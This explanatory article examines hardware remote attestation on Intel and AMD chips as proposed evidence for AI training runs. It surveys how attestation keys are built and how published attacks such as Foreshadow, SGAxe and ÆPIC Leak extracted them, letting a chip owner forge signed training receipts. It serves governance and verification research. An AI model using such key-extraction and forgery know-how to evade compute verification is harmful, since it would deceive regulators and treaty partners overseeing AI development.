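# Extracted attestation keys and forged evidence about AI training runs

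## What does a signed attestation report prove about a training run?

In remote attestation, a computer chip signs a statement about itself and the software it has loaded, so that someone can check the statement without physical access to the machine. Cloud companies offer it to customers who have to put sensitive data on hardware they do not own. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that a company or state that trains a large AI model could also give a regulator or treaty partner statements signed by its chips, as evidence of what it trained, on which data and with how much computing power.

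Both uses depend on the attestation key, a secret number inside each chip that the chip uses to make its signatures. Anyone who copies this key can sign any statement, including one about a training run that never happened. Researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors in several ways. In the governance use, the owner of the chips has the most to gain from extracting a key. The owner is called the prover because it makes the claim about a training run, and the party that checks the claim is called the verifier.

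### From chip to verifier

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the industry's own standards group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment in which outsiders cannot read or alter the data in use, or alter the code. A TEE can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The second kind is usually called a confidential virtual machine. AMD sells the feature as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX.

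Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the whole path of a report on AMD's chips, and they regard Intel's design as different mostly in names and firmware details. The path begins when the host starts the virtual machine. The host supplies the machine's starting memory one page at a time, and a small separate processor on the chip, the secure processor, hashes each page. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and a change to one byte of the data changes it.) Every step folds in the step before:

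new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

The last digest is the measurement. Loading the same code in a different order, or at a different address, gives a different measurement. The measurement covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial RAM disk, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state, but not what the virtual machine loads later, such as files from a disk or code from a network.

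Next the verifier sends a nonce, a new random number. Software inside the virtual machine requests an attestation report from the secure processor and includes the nonce in a 64-byte field, which can hold any data the software chooses. The secure processor adds the measurement, an identifier for the chip, the firmware security version (which shows what security fixes the chip has) and some settings, such as whether debugging is on. It signs the result, about a kilobyte, with the attestation key. Because an old report cannot contain the new nonce, the prover cannot answer the verifier with a copy of one.

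The verifier doesn't already know this chip's key, so it fetches a certificate from AMD. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip at each firmware version. These signatures form the certificate chain. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one, and it should check AMD's list of revoked certificates. The chip's key comes from the root seed, a secret that AMD fuses into the silicon at manufacture.

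If the certificate chain and the signature are both valid, the verifier knows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. It must then check the report's contents. The measurement has to match an expected value, which the verifier can know in advance only if somebody can rebuild the software byte for byte. A timestamp left in one file is enough to break the match. The verifier also checks that debugging is off, the firmware is recent enough and the nonce is correct.

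According to Asad and colleagues, a valid report shows genuine hardware, a firmware version, the exact bytes at launch and the exact 64 bytes that the software supplied. It does not show that nobody has broken into the software since it started, or that the software is correct, because an image with a backdoor also gets a valid measurement.

### What a training receipt would contain

None of those fields describes a training run. The data, the settings and the finished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are loaded or created after launch, so the training software has to hash them itself and put the result in the free field, which the chip signs without checking what it means. A verifier who accepts the result is trusting that the chip is genuine, which implies that the measured software was loaded, and that this software hashes its inputs and outputs honestly. If both are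 true, the hashes in the free field describe what happened.

A training receipt is a signed record that ties a run's code, data, compute and resulting weights together. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a fairly full list of possible fields: dataset versions and sampling policies, training scripts and their revisions, the software environment, the main settings and random seeds, the type of accelerator and its drivers, start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and hashes of the outputs. For governance, the receipt would also need the starting weights, the amount of compute and the identities of the chips. Without the starting weights, a developer could present the last part of a long run as the whole run. The amount of compute matters because some rules depend on it. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.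 The chip identities would let the verifier compare the chips used with those it knows the prover has.

Software alone can sign such a record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a proof of concept in which a platform runs a fixed training workflow, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. The design leaves TEEs to a later version. The platform blocks users from running arbitrary code, because anyone who could might falsify the record. This arrangement is reasonable when an independent party runs the platform, but it offers little assurance when the prover does.

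*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a hardware-signed receipt, with a working prototype on an Intel processor with TDX and one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). It uses property attestation, which shows a verifier that some relation holds between inputs and outputs. Here, the verifier learns that a certain model is the result of training a certain architecture on certain data, without having to see the data or the model. The "proof of training" includes hashes of the training configuration, the architecture, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), the dataset and the trained model, along with a token in which the GPU attests to its own firmware and configuration, and a challenge that serves as a nonce. The version for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, adds a hash of the starting model.

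Attesting to the dataset took the most ingenuity. A large dataset does not fit in protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the host controls, and the host could show one version to the software that hashes it and another to the software that trains on it. Training also reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record together with its position in the dataset as training reads it, then multiply the hashes together modulo a large prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so a full pass over the data always ends in the same value, but replacing or moving a record changes it.

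They tested this by training GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on a corpus of books. With the data on disk, the run took 425 minutes with the measurements and 401 without, an overhead of 5.6%. With the data in memory, the overhead was close to zero. The hashing overhead is therefore no great obstacle. Scale is a bigger one, since the test used one GPU for about seven hours. The team leaves training across many machines to future work and notes that corrupted nodes and the complexity of verification need more study.

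In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider clusters of thousands of chips that run for months. They describe "hardware-backed workload certificates" that would attest that a model came from specific code and data, or that an output came from a specific model and input. When loading a job, the prover would declare whether it is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the weights and data will sit. System software would then test the declaration against the code and the movement of data. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, would keep this checking software in place. They want the software to look inside the cluster because a prover could disguise the real weights as harmless-looking output. To deal with chips that lack the checking software, they suggest that the main processor record the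 identity of every chip in the cluster in the certificate.

Baker and colleagues also ask for completeness, which Chantasantitam and colleagues do not attempt. A valid receipt for one run is no evidence about other runs the prover chose not to mention. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued and report that count in a signed message with a nonce. Another option is to match certificates against the total compute the prover's chips could have delivered. The comprehensive version of workload certificates is only an outline, though they say a limited version exists as open-source software.

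Commercial products prove much less than this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes confidential computing as a feature of two generations of NVIDIA GPU, which must work with an Intel or AMD processor that has a matching feature. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that no vendor sells certificates that bind a single model output to its input and weights. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them weak against an adversary because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. He says purpose-built metering still requires research and development, and finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

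| Part of a receipt | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software at launch, chip identity, firmware version | Product, on AMD and Intel processors; NVIDIA's GPUs attest to their own firmware and configuration |
| Hashes of data, settings, architecture and final weights | Prototype on one GPU (Chantasantitam and colleagues) |
| Hash of starting weights | Prototype, for fine-tuning |
| Start and end times | A field in software-signed records (*Attesting LLM Pipelines*) |
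| Identities of all chips in a cluster | Proposal (Baker and colleagues) |
| Compute used | Proposal; metering requires R&D (Ansari) |
| Assurance that no run is missing | Proposal (Baker and colleagues) |

A signed attestation report doesn't by itself show when the training happened. AMD's report has no date field, and a nonce shows only that the report was signed after the verifier chose that number, so the training could have finished a year earlier.

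### The owner as host and the owner as prover

A hospital that processes patient records on a rented server worries about the host, meaning the cloud company, a rogue administrator there, or an intruder who has taken over the host's software. The chip's secrets are stored in the host's building, but they protect the hospital. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the aim as securing users' data against "the owner/operators of the systems". To cheat, the host would have to attack the machine holding the hospital's data while that machine was running, and would risk its business if anyone found out.

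Chip makers have designed their security promises for this customer. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design treats the host's software as hostile but trusts whoever physically holds the machine not to carry out invasive attacks, such as placing a device on the memory bus (the wires between processor and memory), disturbing the voltage or opening the chip. In a cloud, the same company usually runs the host's software and holds the machine, so AMD's model trusts it only in the second role. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) reports that both AMD and Intel exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, along with side channels, which are leaks through a chip's behaviour, such as its timing. Several teams have shown practical attacks through the memory bus. Asad and colleagues think these confirm that physical attacks belong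 outside the model, though AMD has begun to narrow the exclusion in its firmware.

The industry disagrees about which physical attacks a TEE should address. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts monitoring of the bus as a basic physical attack that a TEE should address, and excludes only long or invasive attacks on the chip. Its stated goal is for attacks by a platform's owner not to be "economically or logically viable", though it acknowledges that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently.

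This arrangement makes sense for the hospital, but most of the reasons for it do not apply in verification, where the owner is the prover. The data and weights already belong to the prover, so nobody needs to keep them secret from it. The secret that matters is the attestation key, which sits in a chip the prover has bought. The prover may have a strong motive to extract it, such as hiding a run that broke a limit. It can take chips out of service, ruin some of them, and employ specialists for as long as it likes, all in private. It also does not have to break a particular machine at a particular moment, since a key from any chip the verifier accepts may be enough. Under an agreement between states, the prover is the kind of attacker for whom the Consortium makes its exception.

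AMD's assumption about the physical host then becomes an assumption that the prover will not attack its own chips, but the verifier is trying to find out whether the prover would cheat. In a draft threat model for attestation, MITRE (2026) contrasts confidential computing with embedded devices, where the attacker often has physical possession of the device. A data centre under verification is more like the embedded case. The prover is somewhat like the buyer of a games console, who can take apart hardware that the manufacturer would like to keep locked.

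The research prototypes make the same assumption as the commercial systems. Chantasantitam and colleagues require that a malicious prover who controls all the host's software and disks be unable to generate false attestations, but they exclude bus attacks and physical swapping of GPUs. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, list untrusted surroundings among the inherent difficulties of verification by the prover's own chips, and suggest measures such as tamper-evident cameras. They judge that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though they allow that existing ones might be good enough.

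Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be unbreakable, only tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces, as with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This lower standard is reasonable, but the traces are useful only if an inspector examines the chip, because an extracted key carries no traces of the attack when it is used elsewhere.

### What the signature rests on

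A verifier checks a signature using the chip's public key, the message and the signature, without examining the chip itself. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes, so a pass shows that someone who held the key signed the message. To conclude that this chip loaded this software, and that the software trained this model, the verifier must also assume that the key is held only by the chip, which is in the prover's possession.

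If a forger has the attestation key, the rest of the attestation process gives no protection. The forger can sign a report containing the measurement of approved software that was never loaded and hashes of data that no machine ever read. The nonce does not help either, because the forger receives it too and can sign it.

Intel's design, for example, includes internal checks that the verifier never sees. The processor first produces a report for use inside the machine and protects it with an authentication code that depends on a hardware key. The quoting enclave, a special program in its own TEE, checks that code and only then signs the quote, which is Intel's name for the attestation report. Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, and confirmed that an attacker who controls the network and the host's software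 cannot forge a result. They assume that the signing key never leaves the quoting enclave. A prover who had that key could forge a quote without the enclave, the processor's authentication code or the virtual machine, and it would pass the same signature check as an honest one.

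## How are attestation keys made, and what should each design contain?

How much a forger can do with one stolen key depends on how the manufacturer made the key. A key may work for one machine or a group of machines, for one firmware version or every version the chip will ever run, and for a few months or the life of the hardware. Intel and AMD have each replaced their first design, AMD because its first kind of key was too useful to a thief, and Intel mainly because its data-centre customers wanted more control.

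### Intel's anonymous group keys

Intel's older kind of TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. SGX ran on home PCs as well as servers. If every processor signed with a key that verifiers could recognise, any service that asked for a quote could track a PC from one visit to the next. Intel used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to prevent this. As Intel describes it, each processor gets a unique signing key that belongs to a group. A verifier learns only that some member of the group signed.

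*CacheQuote* (Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, 2018) describes how the scheme works. An issuer creates one public key for the group and a secret key for itself. Each processor then runs a joining protocol with the issuer to obtain its own secret key, which the issuer never learns. The group public key verifies signatures from every member. Even an issuer and a verifier working together cannot tell which processor made a signature, or whether two signatures came from the same one.

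Anonymity makes it harder to revoke a stolen key, and EPID has two ways to do it. Each secret key includes a number f. For every signature, the processor picks a random value B and publishes B and K = B^f. Computing f from B and K is infeasible. If f becomes known, the revocation manager can put it on a list, and a verifier can then compute B^f for each new signature and reject the signature if the result equals K. If the manager has only a suspicious signature, it lists that signature's B and K, and every later signer has to prove that its own f did not produce that K from that B. The signer needs one proof for each entry, so signing takes longer as the list grows.

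A thief with one member's key cannot work out anyone else's, but can sign as an anonymous member of the group any number of times until the key is revoked. If a verifier asked for quotes from a thousand processors, the thief could produce them all with one stolen key, and the verifier could not tell if the signatures were in the unlinkable form that Dall and colleagues describe. Revocation depends on somebody finding the key or knowing which signature is false, and a prover that extracted a key in private would disclose neither. The signature scheme itself does not tie a key to a firmware version, so to retire keys after a security fix, the issuer would have to make processors join the group again.

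Intel discontinued all versions of EPID attestation on 2 April 2025. In 2018 Dall and colleagues knew of no other attestation provider, and Intel's software encrypted each EPID signature to a fixed public key before sending it. A stolen EPID key should therefore now be of little use for new claims. Intel had already dropped EPID from its large servers. It explained in 2022 that its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors and their successors did not support EPID, mainly because data-centre customers wanted to rely less on Intel's infrastructure. EPID also hid which chip signed, which a verifier of training receipts needs to know.

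### A certified key for each Intel processor

The replacement uses ECDSA, an ordinary signature scheme in which each signer has its own public key. It comes in a package called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which lets customers run their own checking service on their premises. Intel lists DCAP as the only remote attestation that SGX now supports.

Under DCAP, each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key, for which Intel issues a certificate. The quoting enclave generates its own key to sign quotes, and another Intel enclave certifies that key with the Provisioning Certification Key. A verifier follows the signatures from the quote to the quoting enclave's key, then to the processor's key, and finally to Intel's root key. TDX quotes go through the same steps.

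A thief could steal either of the two lower keys. With the quoting enclave's key, the thief can sign quotes in that machine's name. The Provisioning Certification Key is more useful to the thief, who can use it to certify new quoting keys generated on any computer, so replacing the enclave's key does not stop the forgery. Quotes forged with either key lead back to a certificate for one processor, so a verifier who received a thousand quotes supposedly from a thousand machines could see that they all traced back to the same processor.

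Intel also ties the Provisioning Certification Key to the processor's security version. After a fix, the processor derives a new key, Intel certifies it, and verifiers that require the fixed version stop accepting quotes under the old key. A leak should therefore affect only one processor, at the leaked version and earlier versions. This containment relies on a deeper secret, the Root Provisioning Key. According to Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, every processor with SGX contains one, which makes its remote attestation possible.

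### AMD's static key

AMD's first confidential virtual machines, introduced in 2016 as SEV, relied on a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues worked out from AMD's firmware how the chip makes this key (*One Glitch to Rule Them All*, 2021). AMD fuses a secret into each chip, and the secure processor runs it through a standard derivation function to get an ECDSA key. The calculation uses no value that changes, so the chip has the same CEK throughout its life, whatever firmware it runs.

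Reports under this design included the firmware version only as a data field. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that an attacker could therefore install old firmware with a known vulnerability, use it to extract the CEK, and then sign reports listing any version, including the newest. Updating the firmware afterwards didn't help, because the chip kept the same key. According to Buhren and colleagues, a CEK also could not be revoked.

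The design also left the secret exposed for longer than necessary. Shen and Qin note that the later stages of startup could still access the CEK, so a vulnerability in any of them could be enough to leak it.

An attacker with a stolen CEK can therefore forge reports from that one chip, at any firmware version, for as long as anyone accepts this kind of report. AMD's newer processors still have a CEK so that they can run older virtual machines. To get the protection of the later design, a verifier should refuse the older kind of report.

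### AMD's versioned key

AMD introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) with SEV-SNP. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each VCEK is unique to one chip running one combination of firmware versions. On the first chips with SEV-SNP, that combination consists of four version numbers, one each for the boot loader, the secure processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode (patchable low-level code inside the main processor). AMD raises a component's number when it fixes a security flaw in that component. Asad and colleagues note that newer chips add a fifth number.

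The method is a chain of hashes, which is easiest to follow on a made-up chip with one piece of firmware, whose version can only run from 0 to 4. On real chips the numbers can go much higher. Call the made-up chip's root seed s4. Repeated hashing gives the other values:

s3 = H(s4), s2 = H(s3), s1 = H(s2), s0 = H(s1)

H is SHA-384, the hash function AMD also uses for measurements. Anybody can compute H forwards, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards.

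Only the boot ROM, a small program that AMD builds permanently into the chip, should ever read the root seed. When the machine starts, the boot ROM checks AMD's signature on the firmware and reads the version number from the signed header. Suppose the version is 2. The boot ROM hashes the root seed twice, which gives s2, and then computes

k2 = H(some zeros, followed by s2)

It passes k2 to the firmware, together with s1, the next value down the chain. It erases the higher values and locks the root seed. The firmware turns k2 into the VCEK, the key that signs reports.

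| Firmware version | Times the boot ROM hashes the root seed | Values the firmware receives | Versions whose keys the firmware can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | k1 and s0 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 | k2 and s1 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 1 | k3 and s2 | 0 to 3 |

Newer firmware starts from an earlier point in the chain, so it can compute everything that older firmware could, but older firmware cannot compute the values that come earlier in the chain than its own starting point.

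Suppose version 2 has a flaw, and a thief uses it to copy k2 and s1. The thief can then make the keys for versions 2, 1 and 0. AMD fixes the flaw in version 3, and verifiers start to require version 3. Its key comes from k3, which comes from s3, and the thief would have to reverse the hash function to get k3 from k2. The chip can be trusted again after the update because it signs with a key the thief doesn't have. Reinstalling version 2 and attacking it again yields only the same keys. Shen and Qin report that AMD advertises this protection against a return to older firmware as a feature of SEV-SNP.

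The containment still depends on the verifier. A signature made with k2 remains mathematically valid and is rejected only if the verifier's policy requires a later version.

The firmware needs only k2 to sign for its own version, but it receives s1 so that it can also compute the keys of older versions. AMD needs time after an update to make new certificates available, as Asad and colleagues explain, and in the meantime a machine can run new firmware and keep signing with the old version's key. The operator can set the reported version lower than the real one, but the firmware does not allow a higher one.

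The damage from a leak therefore depends on which secret is taken. A thief who copies only the finished VCEK can use it for just one chip at one exact combination of versions, because deriving k2 or s1 from it is infeasible. The values held by the firmware can be used to derive the keys for that version and all older ones, so a flaw in the newest firmware also exposes every earlier key.

Real chips have several components, so the k value for the boot loader becomes the starting point of a new chain for the next component, and so on down to the microcode. The zeros keep these chains separate, because without them k2 would equal s1 and the second chain would repeat values from the first.

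Buhren and colleagues note that a thief with secrets from an old boot loader can continue the chain with any version numbers for the components after it, and so can obtain a valid key for an old boot loader combined with microcode version 255. They do not count this as a flaw, because the report still shows the old boot loader version and the boot loader is the more privileged part. However, a verifier has to set a minimum version for every component, since a high microcode version does not make up for an old boot loader.

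### If the root seed leaks

Everything above assumes that the thief starts below the top of the chain. A thief who has s4 can repeat the boot ROM's work for any version, obtain k0 to k4, and sign as whichever version the verifier currently requires. A firmware update does not help, because every future key comes from the same seed, which AMD cannot change once it is fused into the silicon. The versioned design is then as weak as the static one, though the leak still affects only one chip because each chip has its own seed.

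Certificates do not limit the damage much either. A VCEK certificate lasts seven years, but AMD's servers generate a new one for each request, so expiry alone does not retire a key. (AMD must therefore hold enough secret material to compute any chip's keys itself, which a government checking a rival might want to consider.) AMD also says in its specification that customers may fetch certificates for versions higher than any released firmware, so that they can upgrade without waiting for new certificates, but the same document lists an error for requests above the latest version. If the service does issue these certificates, a thief with the root seed could sign reports as unreleased firmware and get a genuine certificate for the signing key. A verifier that checks only for a minimum version would accept such a report, so verifiers should also reject versions that AMD has not released.

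Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from first-generation SEV-SNP chips using only software. Buhren and colleagues disturbed the voltage on a chip of the same generation and obtained values that the boot ROM had computed directly from the seed, though not the seed itself. These values were enough to derive the keys for every version. Neither team had to break the hash function.

### Hashing the firmware itself

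The VCEK chain depends on a number in the firmware's header, and only AMD's signature connects this number to the code that runs. An attacker who gets the boot ROM to accept their own code can also choose the number. On the toy chip, code that claims to be version 4 would receive k4 and s3, which together give the attacker the keys for every version.

Buhren and colleagues propose replacing the number with a hash of the firmware, following a model called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. In simplified form, the boot ROM would compute

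secret for this firmware = derive(root seed, H(firmware code))

and pass on only the result. Suppose AMD has released builds A and B, and an attacker gets the chip to run a program X. Program X receives a secret that depends on the hash of X. AMD has never certified a key for X, so nobody will trust its signatures. If the attacker instead finds a flaw in the genuine build A and copies its secret while it runs, the theft covers A alone. The secret for B, whether B is older or newer, cannot feasibly be computed from it.

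DICE is less flexible than AMD's scheme. Under AMD's scheme, an update that only adds a feature can leave the version number alone, and the key stays the same. Under DICE, any change to the code changes the key. If AMD released six updates in a year and two of them fixed security flaws, a chip would go through six keys instead of two, and each would need a certificate. New firmware also could not sign with an old build's key while waiting for its own certificate, and AMD could not issue that certificate until the firmware was finished. Buhren and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether switching would be practical without knowing the requirements of AMD's firmware.

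Those are real drawbacks for a cloud company with a large fleet of servers. They might matter less to a verifier of training claims, which already has to keep a list of approved software and could add approved firmware to it.

DICE does not protect against theft of the root seed. The design does not rely on firmware code being secret, so a thief with the seed could hash any approved build and derive that build's key. DICE also assumes that the boot ROM hashes the code it actually loads, and an attacker who could disturb that step might defeat it.

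The table sets out how far the damage from each theft should spread if the rest of the design works as intended.

| Design and stolen secret | Machines the thief can impersonate | Firmware versions | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPID, one processor's key | Any unrevoked member of the group, since signers are anonymous | The signature scheme does not include one | Until revocation; Intel closed the service in April 2025 |
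| Intel's Provisioning Certification Key | One processor | The version that leaked and older ones | Until verifiers require a newer version |
| AMD's static CEK | One chip | All | As long as verifiers accept this kind of report |
| VCEK, the finished signing key | One chip | One exact combination | Until verifiers require a newer version |
| VCEK, the secrets held by firmware | One chip | The version that leaked and older ones | Until verifiers require a newer version |
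| VCEK, the root seed | One chip | All, including future ones | Life of the chip, unless verifiers reject that chip |
| DICE, the secret held by firmware | One chip | One exact build | Until verifiers stop accepting that build |
| DICE, the root seed | One chip | Every build whose code the thief has | Life of the chip, unless verifiers reject that chip |

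## How did software attacks extract attestation keys from Intel SGX?

Intel designed SGX to protect an enclave even when the machine's operating system is hostile. In four attacks published between 2018 and 2022, researchers got past that protection using only software running on the same machine. Three of the attacks extracted an attestation key, and the fourth extracted part of one.

### Foreshadow

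A modern processor starts on later steps of a program before it knows whether the earlier ones were allowed, and it discards the results if one was not. Any data the discarded work touched is still in a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. If a secret determined which of several items the discarded work loaded from memory, that item now loads faster than the others, so a program can work out the secret by timing the loads.

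Meltdown, an earlier attack of this kind, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, but it failed against enclaves. When software outside an enclave tries to read enclave memory, the processor returns a dummy value instead of raising an error, so the instructions it runs ahead of time get only that value.

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the steps the processor runs ahead receive the real data instead of the dummy. The processor normally looks up an address in the page table, the operating system's map from the addresses programs use to physical locations in memory, then applies the enclave rules and substitutes the dummy. If the page table marks the address as absent, the processor abandons the lookup and never reaches the enclave rules. However, *Foreshadow-NG* (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) explains that by then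 the processor has already taken a physical location from the invalid entry and checked whether the L1 cache, its smallest and fastest, holds a copy of the data there. If so, the steps running ahead receive that data and compute with it until the processor deals with the error. Weisse and colleagues suspect that Intel ran the page table and cache checks in parallel for speed.

Foreshadow could read an enclave's data only while it was in the L1 cache. SGX relies on the operating system to move enclave memory in and out of a small protected area, and loading a page back in left a decrypted copy in that cache. An attacker who controlled the operating system could therefore read an enclave even when it was not running, as Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*. Other attacks on SGX at the time needed an exploitable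 pattern in the enclave's own code, which a careful programmer could remove, but Foreshadow worked on enclaves with no such flaw.

Van Bulck and colleagues used the Foreshadow attack on two enclaves written by Intel, the quoting enclave and the Launch Enclave, which controls what other enclaves may start on a machine. Between uses, the attestation key is stored on the machine's ordinary disk, encrypted with a sealing key that the processor will recompute only for authorized enclaves. The team read the sealing key out of the quoting enclave and used it to decrypt the attestation key.

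The Foreshadow team then tested the keys by using them. With the launch secret, they started rogue enclaves in production mode. They also forged local attestation, in which an enclave identifies itself to another enclave on the same machine, and remote attestation, in which it identifies itself to a distant verifier. Intel's attestation service approved the remote forgeries. On the attack's website, the team reports convincing a remote party that a genuine enclave was running, when the code was running outside SGX and under their full control.

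### Why one key affected millions of machines

Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the keys they extracted affected millions of devices, not only the ones they attacked. EPID signatures are anonymous within a group, so any quote from the group might have been signed with a stolen key.

Anonymity also defeated the common precaution of asking several machines and trusting the majority. *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Town Crier, a service that used SGX to supply outside data to programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A program could take a majority vote among many SGX machines, but an attacker with a single key could cast all the votes.

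They note, however, that EPID also had a pseudonymous mode, in which a verifier could tell that two quotes came from the same machine without learning which one, and that the fully anonymous mode was not the recommended default. A verifier using the recommended setting could have noticed that quotes supposedly from a thousand machines all came from one, so the damage to trust was partly due to verifiers' choices.

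How far Foreshadow discredited SGX itself is debatable. Anjuna, a company that helps customers use SGX, quotes the 2018 paper as saying that the attack exploited an implementation bug and did not undermine the architecture. In their 2019 article, Van Bulck and colleagues called the SGX design brittle because a failure of confidentiality led to a cascade of other failures. Both statements seem right to me, because Intel could repair the bug, but attestation would still fail whenever a new bug exposed the key.

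One group of researchers told Intel about the flaw on 3 January 2018, and a second group found it independently and reported it on 23 January. Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all Core processors with SGX, in the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not its Atom chips. Intel also found two related flaws, which might let a program read the operating system's memory or let one virtual machine on a cloud server read another's. Updates to microcode and operating systems addressed the flaws, partly by clearing secrets from the L1 cache, and later processors have a fix in hardware. Machines also had to obtain new attestation keys, because the updates didn't invalidate keys that had already been stolen.

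### CacheQuote

An attack published by Dall and colleagues in the same year shows that a leak of key material does not always permit forgery. They measured how long one of the quoting enclave's calculations took, rather than reading its memory.

An EPID secret key has four parts, A, x, y and f. The number f belongs to the processor, and the other three together are the issuer's signature on f. Each time the processor signs, it publishes two numbers, s and c, which satisfy

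s = r + c × f (modulo a large prime)

Here r is a new random number that the enclave keeps secret. If an attacker knows nothing about r, s and c reveal nothing about f. But the enclave's code skipped any zeros at the front of r, so it ran fewer rounds when r was small. An attacker who controlled the operating system could count the rounds by watching the cache. Intel's programmers had disguised the other steps of the same calculation to prevent leaks of this type.

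Suppose the count shows that the first seven binary digits of r are zeros, which happens in about one signature in 128. Then c × f must be close to s, and only about one in 128 of the possible values of f fits. A second such signature cuts the remaining candidates by a similar factor. Since f has 256 binary digits and 37 × 7 is 259, about 37 of these signatures should be enough. Dall and colleagues used 37. They needed 10,600 signatures to find them, because their automatic method recognised fewer than half of the useful ones. The final calculation took seconds at most. They tested the attack on a Dell laptop with a Skylake processor.

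Anyone who knows f can recognise that processor's signatures, including those made before the attack, so the processor is no longer anonymous. The leak does not allow forgery, because a signer must also prove knowledge of A, x and y, which the attack does not reveal. Dall and colleagues claim only that signatures can be linked to a machine. Only Intel could do even that, because only Intel could decrypt the signatures, so the researchers had to substitute their own encryption key to test the linking.

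A verifier of training claims would almost welcome this leak, because it would show which chip had signed. Dall and colleagues reported the flaw to Intel in January 2018 and do not mention a fix in their paper. Whether Intel fixed it matters little now that the company has closed its EPID service.

### SGAxe

By 2020 Intel had released several rounds of fixes for attacks like Foreshadow. Van Schaik and colleagues tested these fixes on a Core i9-9900K, a Coffee Lake Refresh processor with hardware protection against Foreshadow. They installed the latest microcode and Intel's latest quoting enclave. Before the attack, they checked the machine with Intel's attestation service, which reported that the machine was trusted.

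SGAxe built on CacheOut, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. Data moving between caches passes through small buffers inside the processor. Earlier attacks had read these buffers, so Intel had the processor overwrite them whenever it switched from one program to another. CacheOut forced the victim's data out of the L1 cache after the overwrite, which put the data back into a buffer where the attacker could read it. The attack needed a processor feature that operating systems had switched off on machines of this type. The researchers switched it back on, which an attacker could also do, since SGX assumes that the attacker controls the operating system.

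Like Foreshadow, the attack targeted the quoting enclave's sealing key. Intel's code erased this key immediately after using it, so the team halted the enclave before the erasure. They read about 84% of the bytes correctly on average. The encryption method expands its key into a longer series of related values, so they used the relations between those values to find and correct the errors, which took seconds on a laptop. They could then decrypt the attestation keys for both the anonymous and pseudonymous modes.

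The researchers sent Intel an obviously forged quote. The field for the enclave's measurement read "This enclave should not be trusted", and the field for arbitrary data contained the opening of "Mary had a little lamb". Intel's service returned "OK" because it was checking whether a valid key had signed the quote, and one had. A newer version of the service would have added a warning that the software on such machines might need hardening, but it gave that warning for nearly all Intel machines then available.

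The researchers also moved the keys to a Whiskey Lake machine that could not pass attestation because of a known problem with its built-in graphics. With the stolen keys it passed, and Intel's service identified it as the Coffee Lake machine. A prover could likewise use a key from a single chip to sign for hardware that would otherwise fail attestation.

The researchers had told Intel about the attack in October 2019, and they published their first SGX results on 27 January 2020. Intel told them that it would release microcode updates on 9 June 2020. For more than four months, the weakness was public while a fully updated machine could still be vulnerable and receive Intel's approval. A verifier can't use the firmware security version in a quote to detect a flaw that has no fix yet.

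### ÆPIC Leak

Van Schaik and colleagues quote Intel as saying that enclave developers are responsible for preventing side-channel attacks. This position was already hard to apply to attacks that could read an idle enclave, and it did not cover the next attack.

Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022), in *ÆPIC Leak*, found a bug that let attackers read secret data directly instead of inferring it from timing. The bug was in the interrupt controller, the part of a processor that decides when to interrupt a task for a more urgent one. Software communicates with the controller through a range of addresses, some of which have no defined purpose. On the affected chips, reading one of those addresses returned data left over in a queue between two levels of cache, and that data could come from an enclave.

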